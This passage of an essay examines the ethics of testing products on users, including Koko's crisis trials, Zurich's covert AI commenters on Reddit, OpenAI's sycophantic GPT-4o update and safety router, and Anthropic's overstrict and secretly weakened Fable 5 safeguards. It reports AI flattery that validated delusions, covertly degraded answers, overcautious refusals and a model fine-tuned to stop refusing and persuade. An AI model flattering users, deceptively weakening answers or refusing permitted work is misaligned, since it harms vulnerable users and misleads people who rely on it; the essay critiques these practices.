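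While people were still arguing about this, OkCupid's co-founder Christian Rudder announced that his site experimented on people too. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, Rudder (2014) wrote that most ideas are bad, that websites use experiments to sort them out, and that anyone who uses the internet is in hundreds of experiments at once.

OkCupid gives each pair of users a match percentage, and Rudder suspected that the score might work only because people believed it. Ordinary records couldn't settle this, because users always saw the score the site had calculated. So OkCupid told some pairs with a 30% match that they were a 90% match. Prisco (2014) reports that the false scores went to a "small sample" of couples. According to Quartz's *OkCupid experimented on users and proved everyone just looks at the pictures*, these pairs became more likely to answer each other and to exchange at least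 four messages. The site later told them their real scores.

OkCupid didn't need an ethics board's approval because it was a private company. The likely harm was a few wasted evenings, although a false score could lead someone to meet a person they would otherwise have avoided. OkCupid told its users something it believed to be untrue, rather than just omitting posts, as Facebook had. But it corrected the lie with the people it had misled, whereas the public learned of Facebook's test from a journal article.

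### Koko's trials on people in crisis

Koko is a service where people post their problems anonymously and other users reply. Its trials come closest to a test of refusals, because they varied what the service showed to people in danger. The first ran in August and September 2017 and appears in a 2019 paper by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*. Robert Morris co-founded Koko, and Jaroszewski and Nock were at Harvard.

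Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of its app, with the same tool it used to compare features such as colour schemes. Software scanned their posts for signs of crisis, and human moderators decided the uncertain cases. The software and moderators flagged 1,580 users, all of whom got a list of crisis services such as a suicide hotline. Those in the control arm then carried on as usual.

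In the other arm, the app asked users how likely they were to try the services. About 22% said "very likely", and the app let them continue directly because the researchers thought it would be unethical to add a step before these users could get help. It asked the others what was holding them back and offered a short answer to each worry. For example, a user who feared that a hotline would send the police could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

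Some hours later, Koko asked the flagged users whether they had used any of the services. Among those who replied, 48.9% in the arm with the extra step said yes, compared with 39.8% in the control arm. But only 41.3% replied. If we assume everyone else used nothing, the figures drop to 20.5% and 16.1%. The result is encouraging, but it relies on self-reports, and the trial didn't measure whether the extra step prevented any self-harm.

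Users had accepted terms that let Koko collect their posts and share them for research, which isn't the same as agreeing to an experiment. Koko didn't record participants' ages, but the average age in a separate survey of its users was about 18, so many participants were probably minors. After Koko had run the trial, Harvard's ethics board approved the analysis of the existing anonymous data. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still haven't settled how much an app should tell its users about such experiments.

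*Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias et al., 2023) describes another trial, which Koko ran in August and September 2022. Users aged 18 to 25 who typed words such as "depression" on sites like Tumblr ended up in a conversation with Koko's chatbot. If their answers suggested they were at risk, the chatbot randomly gave them either a crisis hotline number or a one-minute exercise. The exercise included a picture of a cat and asked what had upset them, how they might cope and whom they could talk to. It ended with a safety plan and details of a hotline.

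Among the 374 participants, those who did the exercise reported a larger drop in hopelessness ten minutes later. They were also more than twice as likely to say they had used the resources they were given. But anyone who quit the exercise halfway may have left without the hotline details. The 2017 trial had avoided that risk by showing everyone those details first.

Participants again consented only by accepting a privacy policy and terms of service. Stony Brook University, where one of the researchers worked, decided that its part of the project wasn't research on human subjects, because Koko had designed the study and collected the data. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, condemned the trial for testing unproven interventions on people who might be suicidal. Morris replied that asking for extra consent at that moment would have driven many people away and cut them off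 from help.

Morris is right that a consent form can be a barrier to someone in crisis, but that only excuses Koko for not asking for consent at that moment. It could have told people about the two versions when it contacted them ten minutes later.

The review boards at Cornell, Harvard and Stony Brook all treated the experiment, which the company ran, as separate from their own researchers' work. Each decision may have been correct under the rules, but as a result none of the three boards weighed the risk to participants before the experiment began.

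Koko's best-known experiment was arguably its least secretive. In October 2022, it let users draft replies to other users with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, then edit, send or discard the drafts. Morris disclosed the test in January 2023 in a Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, and reported that it covered about 30,000 messages. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than those written by humans alone, and response times halved. But Morris said the approach stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages.

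Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people who came to it for support. In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris said that "people" had meant himself and his team, and that each message carried a note saying it was written with Koko Bot. Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023) also says that recipients could always see when the bot had helped. Koko had stopped the test after a few days because the messages felt sterile. It hadn't sought an ethics board's approval, and after the outcry it said that its clinical advisers would discuss whether to seek it in future.

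If the note was as clear as Morris says, the deception that people objected to didn't happen. Still, recipients wouldn't know from a note about how a message was written that they were in a test or could decline. The ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because helpers apparently decided when to use a draft and may have used it for the easier messages.

### The University of Zurich's invented commenters

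Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. People post an opinion there, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short draft of the results, explains that earlier studies of AI persuasion often relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed. The team wanted to study persuasion among people who didn't know.

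The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI comment. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the comments for harmful content. An account that appeared to belong to a person then posted the chosen reply, usually after about 15 minutes.

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
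| --- | --- | --- |
| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI that also had a profile of the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary users | 3% | 2–3% |

The gap between the AI and people is less impressive than it looks. The researchers never randomized posts between an AI and a human, and the 3% figure for people covers all direct replies, however hastily written, while the AI posted the best of 16 drafts. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, leaving out those later deleted.

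The comparison between the kinds of AI comment is sounder, and it counts against the most intrusive kind, which was based on a profile of the poster. A model built each profile by reading the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessing their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. These comments did no better, within the margin of error, than comments based on the post alone.

The forum bans undisclosed AI, and its moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them afterwards. The moderators told members in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had told the moderators that they checked every comment for harm, so someone on the research team had presumably read these comments and approved them.

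The university's ethics committee reviewed the study, but the review had little effect. According to the moderators, the committee had authorized arguments based on people's values, and the team switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again. The university told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions weren't legally binding. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university's first response, which defended publication by saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers hadn't followed the committee's recommendations.

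The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the commission promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before future experiments. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish.

The experiment also harmed the forum as a whole. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether members would still trust that they were arguing with people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The researchers had reported that no user said they suspected AI. But a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

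The researchers argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone. But researchers can't learn from old discussions whether a poster would have changed their mind after reading a new comment, just as they can't learn from old chat logs what would have happened if an AI had answered a request it refused. This gave the researchers some reason to want a field experiment, but it didn't entitle them to run one on this forum. The moderators say they would have refused permission, which was already fairly clear from the rule against undisclosed AI. The team could have looked for a forum willing to host the study, or recruited people who agreed beforehand to argue with a mixture of humans and AI.

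### When a test is no worse than a policy

Meyer's argument is most convincing when the organization could acceptably give either A or B to everyone, because then nobody in the test gets anything they could reasonably have complained about outside it. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) uses surveys to show that people can object even then.

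By this standard, the argument doesn't justify OkCupid's experiment, because no dating site could defend showing false scores to all its users. It doesn't justify the Zurich team's experiment either, because the forum had already decided not to allow undisclosed AI comments.

Facebook has a better case. It was already choosing which posts people saw, and Kramer and colleagues note that some researchers thought friends' happy posts made people feel worse by comparison, so showing fewer of them might have been an improvement. Facebook could have made that change for everyone, and most users would probably never have noticed. This is a fair defence of randomizing the feed, but accepting a data policy is not the same as giving informed consent.

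Koko's 2017 trial fits the argument best. Every user in crisis got the usual list of services, and half also got something extra that Koko could reasonably have given to everyone. Caplan's objection to unproven interventions is weaker than it sounds, because the standard approach is hardly proven either. Cohen and colleagues point out that little research has examined whether young people use the hotlines that platforms automatically show them.

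A company could test some changes to refusals on the same basis. For example, it could compare two versions of a reply that refers people to a poison control line. If experts would accept either version for every user, it seems odd to let the company switch everyone from one to the other but forbid it to compare them.

The argument is weakest when one arm removes a protection already supported by evidence. After 2017, Koko had some evidence that answering people's worries got more of them to crisis services, so a new trial that withheld those answers from half the people in crisis would be harder to justify than the first. Withholding them from half would not be acceptable just because withholding them from everyone would be worse.

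A looser arm that gives out the painkiller figure falls somewhere between these cases. The company can use Meyer's argument to justify giving the figure to some users at random only if it would be willing to announce tomorrow that its chatbot now gives the figure to everyone. In that case, a test is more cautious than giving it to everyone.

The company refuses the question now, which suggests that it wouldn't be willing. But it may have introduced that refusal for everyone without any evidence that refusing protects people. Anyone who demands proof before the company loosens the rule should also ask what proof it had for making the rule.

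Changing a product for everyone has one advantage over a test, because users can compare their experiences. When OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o, users soon posted examples of the same strange behaviour. In a small test, each of them might have thought it was a fluke. The advantage is smaller for rare and private harms such as overdoses, which users are unlikely to notice even if everyone has the new version.

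A test doesn't automatically detect such harms either. Facebook counted words, and Koko relied on people's own reports of whether they had sought help.

Meyer's argument for assigning people at random also doesn't depend on secrecy, since a company can do this openly. The oxygen trial in premature babies showed that two acceptable treatments can carry different risks, so participants have good reason to want to know about the test. Koko could have told people when they opened an account that it was comparing two ways of presenting crisis services, and that everyone who seemed to be in crisis would get the full list. Such a notice would probably have changed the results very little.

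## AI companies' tests on their own users

There is no well-known case of an AI company randomly giving some users answers that its own policy rules out, but a company could have run such a test without publishing it, and a user who gets an unusually frank answer can't tell that someone else got a refusal. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) examined what OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek publish about protecting users, and found that their technical documents give readers little idea of how the companies adjust a model in response to risks to individuals. An experiment on refusals could easily go unmentioned in such documents.

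A company could also run a looser arm by accident. New versions of a chatbot differ from old ones in many ways at once, and OpenAI tries promising versions on a small number of users before releasing them. If one of these versions happens to refuse less, those users are in a looser arm. Something similar happened in April 2025, when an A/B test gave some users a version of GPT-4o that flattered them, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage flattery.

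### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that each update went through:

- Staff ran the new version on standard sets of test questions about subjects such as maths and coding.
- Experienced model designers talked to it to judge whether it seemed helpful and respectful, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check".
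- Safety evaluations looked mostly at harm by malicious users, but also at answers about suicide and health.
- A small A/B test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies, and how much people used the chatbot.

Engineers built many candidates for the April update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. The winner was known inside the company as HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

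The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI knew what the problem was and released HH anyway. In both accounts, OpenAI released HH because of the favourable results from users.

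OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One of them jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the plan "has potential". OpenAI says the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Late on Sunday, engineers changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

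Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, called GG, was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The company didn't want to go back any further because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so it probably explains few of these cases. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have happened with a less flattering chatbot.

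### A test that rewarded the fault

The A/B test measured approval and return visits, and flattery can increase both. The test was also less informative because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal for the update, then used ratings of the same kind to judge the result. A larger test would have had the same flaws and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

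Nobody was measuring harm in either arm of the test. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence campaigns, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. When the company looked for signs of distress, after August 2025, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, a test group of 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. HH could have made all 70 worse without visibly lowering the group's average rating, and some of them might have given it a thumbs-up.

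The same measures would mislead a company that tested refusals. Kireyev found that users of several models are less likely to continue after a refusal, so a version that refused less would tend to win on return visits even if a stricter version saved lives. If the chatbot gave out the painkiller figure, the grateful parent and the person planning an overdose might both rate the answer highly, and the company couldn't tell the two ratings apart. Even if it tracked serious harm, it might need hundreds of thousands of users to detect a change, because such harm is so rare.

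Commercial pressure makes it harder for a company to ignore usage figures. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a "Code Orange" to all staff and wrote that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Employees with a target like that will find it hard to argue for a test version that users like less, so the company needs somebody who can stop a release however good its usage figures are.

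After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. In some cases, it would add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which users try a new version and give feedback before its launch.

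Opt-in testing improves on the April test because alpha testers have agreed to take part, know they are using something new, and can compare it with what they had before. They would probably have noticed HH's flattery, since other users noticed it within days. An alpha phase would reveal much less about refusals. People who like trying new software may differ from people in crisis, and few testers will have a poisoned toddler during the weeks of the test. Testers can pretend to have such an emergency, but that shows only what the chatbot would reply, not what would happen next.

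### ChatGPT's safety router

At the start of September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. OpenAI began testing this stricter handling later that month. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, links the change to incidents in which ChatGPT had validated users' delusions.

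Many users learned of the system only when the model they had chosen started to behave differently. Turley then explained it in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI. When a message touched on a sensitive or emotional topic, a router could pass it to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, which OpenAI considered better at handling such topics. Each switch applied to a single message. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

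In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield reports that paying customers were furious. They couldn't turn the router off and often couldn't tell when it had switched models. One complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". Nield compares the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on when there are no children in the house. On OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* describes a subscriber who wanted to know whether the company would let people opt out or keep a chat on one model. Support staff had told the subscriber that the switching was a test.

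OpenAI had announced a routing plan weeks earlier. But The Decoder, a news site about AI, points out that the September announcement presented routing as a safeguard for "acute distress", while Turley's statement covered any sensitive or emotional conversation. Users can ask which model is active, but they have little reason to unless they already suspect a switch. A label on each rerouted reply would have answered much of the criticism, though OpenAI would have had to word it carefully because it could make someone in distress feel flagged.

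Some evidence suggests that the router sent people to a better model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. It gave advice suited to the person's condition where the older model might only have suggested a crisis line, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that a later update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory replies by 65–80%.

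These findings concern the quality of the replies, and we don't know whether fewer people came to harm. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. A person in crisis who felt that way might have stopped talking to ChatGPT, which could have helped or hurt them depending on whom they talked to instead. Turley called the router a test, but his statement mentions no comparison group. Without one, OpenAI couldn't separate the router's effect on users from the effects of other changes that autumn.

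### Claude Fable 5's fallback

Anthropic took a similar approach when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but told users each time it switched models. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked requests for signs of dangerous work in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a rival model. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any request the classifiers flagged. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that a reply from Opus was far better for the user than a refusal.

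Anthropic admitted that Fable 5's safeguards were too strict. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that its cybersecurity classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes a harmful request less likely to get through, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company applied the stricter policy to everyone instead of assigning users at random, so the launch wasn't an A/B test.

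Anthropic at first blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology requests. By August it had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests. The requests that Anthropic now let Fable 5 answer included everyday questions about symptoms and lab results.

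Anthropic defends the original policy by saying that the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. That is a good argument for releasing the model, but it also means that people with biology questions got worse answers so that programmers and others could have Fable 5 sooner. The burden was fairly light because Opus is a capable model, and it would have been heavier if the classifiers had produced flat refusals.

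Sending a request to a weaker model works when the danger comes from the stronger model's special abilities. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 could help someone develop a biological weapon in ways that no other source could. But the dangerous dose of a common painkiller is public information, and a weaker model may provide it just as well. When a person in crisis asks for that dose, switching models protects them only if the other model handles the conversation better, as OpenAI hoped its router would ensure.

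Anthropic (2026) also asked users to report mistaken flags with a thumbs-down, a feedback command or an appeal form. This is an easy way to find such mistakes, but it will seldom reveal requests that the safeguards should have caught but missed. LiSA, the guardrail that corrects itself from users' reports, has the same limitation. A company that relied mainly on such reports would keep loosening its safeguards without learning when it had gone too far.

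### Answers that Anthropic secretly weakened

Fable 5 launched with one more restriction, which Anthropic intended users not to notice. When a request seemed to concern the development of advanced language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well than it could. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, a long safety document published with the model, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). The methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that advanced language models could speed up their own development, and that building competing models with Claude already broke its terms of service.

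The statement was on page 13 of the 319-page system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Researchers found it within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the kind of research it was hindering elsewhere. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own project to build an AI scientist, complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help.

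Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible. It explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it for weaknesses (quoted in Willison, 2026). It said it could aim a hidden one more narrowly, and so release the model quickly with few mistaken flags. The company now considered hiding the safeguard for these reasons the wrong trade-off.

The explanation is plausible, but hiding the safeguard also made its mistakes harder to find. A researcher who doesn't know that Claude is weakening its answers can't appeal. They may blame their own idea for the poor result and abandon it, and Anthropic would never hear about it. A secretly weakened answer can therefore be worse than a refusal. If a chatbot plainly refuses to give the painkiller figure, the parent knows to ask someone else, but after a vague and reassuring reply they may stop looking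 for help.

Howard's objection also applies to stricter policies in general. A company can benefit from refusing more requests, so a stricter policy doesn't prove that its motive is safety. In this case, the refusals would have hindered Anthropic's competitors. Reviewers should ask who benefits from a stricter test policy, just as they would for a looser one.

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was advertising that its safeguards interrupted users less often. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions with its new models, and roughly 60% fewer per session in cybersecurity for some users. OpenAI warned its customers that the safeguards on its Astra model might interrupt legitimate work. In November, while Anthropic was preparing to go public, The New Republic published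 Barnes's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). The title fits the Fable 5 launch in van de Poel's broad sense of a test, which is learning about a technology by letting society use it, but not in the sense of a randomized comparison.

### A dispute with little at stake

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a plan mode in which it proposes what to do before it changes any code. In March 2026, users objected to unannounced tests of this mode. A bad plan can waste a programmer's time but rarely endangers anyone, so the dispute helps to separate objections about secrecy from objections about physical harm. Goldman mentions similar complaints earlier in 2026, when Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code and developers said it performed worse.

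Professionals have a practical reason to want to know about such tests. If the tool suddenly gives worse plans, a programmer who doesn't know about the test may spend hours looking for the fault in their own instructions. Two colleagues in different test groups may get different results from the same request and be unable to work out why. Many would probably accept a test if the company told them about it and let them switch back.

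A test on programmers is fairly simple ethically, because telling them about it puts little burden on the company and hardly affects anyone's safety. With the painkiller question, telling people about the test might change what they ask or which answer they trust, but people who aren't told could lose much more than an afternoon's work.

### Whether stricter tests need less justification

It seems natural to let companies test extra refusals more freely than extra answers. The stricter arm gives nobody a dangerous figure they didn't already have and puts no partner at greater risk of poisoning. A refused user can usually ask elsewhere, but the company can't take back a figure that a user has read. Many people also think it is worse to help cause a death than to fail to prevent one.

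These are good reasons when other help is easy to find, but not when someone needs an answer immediately. Suppose a company's chatbot currently gives the painkiller figure, and a stricter arm of the test refuses it to 10,000 people. By the earlier figures, 100 of them are in crisis and one of those would die if given the answer, so refusing saves one life. Suppose also that another 500 are parents whose child has swallowed tablets, and that one of these children dies because a bare refusal delays treatment. The stricter arm then causes as many deaths as it prevents.

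Those numbers are invented, and the true ones could favour either arm. But the second death is much easier to overlook, as harm from refusals usually is, so a company can think its test of stricter refusals is harmless when it isn't.

The company can reduce this danger by referring people in the stricter arm to a poison line instead of flatly refusing. It should also exempt anyone who says that a person has already swallowed something, and it shouldn't present a weakened answer as a full one. A stricter test needs less justification than a looser one if the company takes these precautions, but it may need just as much if the company doesn't.

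Another difficulty is that "stricter" and "looser" only describe an arm in relation to the current policy. Suppose a company that currently refuses to give the figure wants to compare refusing with giving it. Reviewers would object because the test needs a looser arm. The company could instead give the figure to everyone for a month and then propose to test refusals on half its users. This would count as a stricter test, although the two groups would get the same replies as in the test that reviewers had rejected. In the meantime, every user would have been exposed to the looser policy.

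The current policy matters somewhat, because people may rely on it. A parent who got a useful answer last month may turn to the chatbot first in an emergency, and if it suddenly refuses, they lose time they would otherwise have spent phoning someone. This is a reason to take more care when testing stricter policies. Reviewers should still judge a test by what each group of users will receive. If they considered only whether the tested policy was stricter than the current one, they would reward companies for loosening the current policy first.

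## Studies with volunteers and surveys of the public

Since 2025, several teams have also studied refusals with people who agreed to take part, mostly by paying them a few dollars to read and rate an AI's replies. Other researchers have surveyed the public about whether organizations should run experiments on people at all.

### How volunteers react to refusals

In the study by Zheng and colleagues, 480 Americans each asked four chatbots two questions apiece, producing 3,840 rated replies. The questions all sounded innocent, and the researchers supplied the motive. For example, a participant who asked how to make fire without matches had to imagine either preparing for a camping trip or planning to burn evidence of a crime. Half the participants got full answers when their motive was innocent and refusals when it was harmful. The other half got the reverse.

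The refusals came in four styles. The chatbot could flatly refuse, refuse and give a reason, redirect the user to something safer, or partly comply. These are the average ratings on a seven-point scale, worked out from the study's estimates:

| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | 5.5 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
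| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.2 |

Partial compliance lowered satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did, but many participants apparently thought they had got most of what they wanted. Zheng and colleagues wrote the partial replies to be deliberately vague, without saying that they left anything out. When participants rated how far the chatbot had done what they asked, partial replies scored only 1.3 points below full answers, while flat refusals scored 4.2 points below.

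That is a serious drawback for the painkiller question, because a parent may mistake a vague reply for the whole answer and stop looking for help. The answers that Anthropic secretly weakened carry the same risk. With redirection, the chatbot avoids this problem by openly declining before it offers something else, but participants liked redirection much less. They may therefore have preferred partial compliance partly because they did not notice that the chatbot had withheld something.

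The motive made almost no difference to what participants considered ethical. It accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in their ratings, while the style of the reply accounted for about 22%. People may approve of whatever gets them an answer. Or the questions, including one about the benefits of a balanced diet, may have been so mild that answering them seemed right whatever the motive. Some participants may also have forgotten to play their part, which the researchers couldn't check. In any case, a company shouldn't treat users' approval of an answer as evidence that it was right to give it.

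Zheng and colleagues report that people reacted worse to a refusal when they were playing a harmful role, but their estimates for flat refusals seem to imply the opposite. Compared with when the chatbot fully answered an innocent request, satisfaction was about 3.9 points lower when it flatly refused an innocent request and about 3.3 points lower when it flatly refused a harmful one. Wrongful refusals may therefore annoy people somewhat more than justified ones, but the difference is too small for a company to tell the two apart by how annoyed users are.

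Refusing can also protect people from false answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 replies each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. About half the answers were true, and the rest were deliberately false. In four of the five groups, the AI also said two or four times that it couldn't answer. When it gave a reason, it was lack of knowledge, so these weren't safety refusals.

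On a five-point scale, participants' satisfaction averaged about 3.8 for true answers, 3.0 for false ones and between 1.2 and 1.9 for refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so they weren't simply fooled, but they still preferred them to no answer. People seem to support refusals in principle even though they dislike receiving them. When the researchers asked afterwards whether it is more ethical for an AI to refuse than to risk giving false information, average agreement was 4.1 out of 5.

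Adding a short reason to refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.2 to 1.9 when the AI refused twice, but when it refused four times, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. A company whose AI refuses many kinds of question probably can't make up for it with better explanations.

Participants who disliked uncertainty were worse at telling true answers from false ones, and they preferred the AI that never refused. If the same is true of real users, the people who complain most about refusals may be the most likely to believe a wrong answer. A company that loosened its policy to please them would increase the risk to people who are less able to notice it.

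### Showing people bad replies safely

Volunteers sometimes have to see replies that no company would want to give its customers. Zheng and colleagues limited the risk by screening every reply for harmful content and admitting only adults. Participants acted out a motive the researchers had invented, so nobody had to reveal a real plan to hurt someone.

Nahar and colleagues took a larger risk by deceiving their participants. They said the study was about judging accuracy and didn't mention that some answers were deliberately false. They had also generated all the replies beforehand and used a typing animation to make them look live. An ethics board approved the study, and participants agreed to take part, though not to being deceived. At the end, the researchers explained both deceptions and gave participants the number of a crisis line.

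The study used deception fairly carefully, but its debriefing was incomplete. Each participant read seven to nine false answers, but the published debriefing text corrects only one, about whether lawyers may lie for their clients. A participant could have left still believing a false claim about health. The researchers could have fixed this by listing the true answer to every question. A study of painkiller doses would have to do at least that, and also reach people who quit halfway and never saw the debriefing.

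In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) warned participants about possible manipulation without spoiling the study. They were studying dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate or deceive users. In video interviews, 34 adults aged 18 to 29 compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one in each of 11 situations. The consent form warned them that some replies might be misleading or emotionally manipulative, and they could skip any situation they objected to. None did, although two other people withdrew from the study. The interviewers didn't say that every pair contained one manipulative reply, so participants still had to spot it themselves.

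Participants often failed to recognize when a chatbot was being manipulative. Nearly all of them (31 of 34) noticed when it slipped product recommendations into advice about sleep, but only half recognized excessive flattery as manipulation. When a user announced that they had stopped taking their medication, the chatbot praised their courage, and one participant called this reply "heart-warming". These participants had an interviewer asking them whether anything seemed manipulative. Users chatting alone would presumably notice less, so a company can't rely on them to report harmful replies.

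*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an experiment in which one group gets a model that refuses less. The researchers started with a version of Meta's Llama model that someone had already altered to refuse less. It still refused some instructions to be more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied, and then trained one version further on persuasive arguments. They randomly assigned 835 volunteers to read texts from one of these models, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. The texts covered ten political questions, such as whether the United States should keep the penny or ban fossil fuels.

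The version with extra training in persuasion shifted readers' opinions about 0.3 standard deviations more than the version trained only on conspiracy material. GPT-4's texts shifted opinions no more than the neutral texts did. The difference is modest but real, and readers may have kept their new opinions after the study ended. That hardly matters when the subject is the penny but would matter much more if it were vaccines, so researchers who want to show volunteers a model with its refusals removed need to choose the subject carefully as well as obtain consent.

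### A month with an assigned chatbot

All of these studies were over within a couple of hours, but a longer one shows that researchers can vary a chatbot's behaviour for weeks with users' consent. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a randomized study of 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The researchers also asked participants about loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot. People who used it more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so this doesn't prove that heavy use was the cause.

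A company could study refusals by giving a stricter or a looser version of its AI to volunteers who know that the versions differ. Unlike the anonymous users in an ordinary A/B test, the volunteers would have agreed to let researchers contact them, so the company could ask what they did after a refusal.

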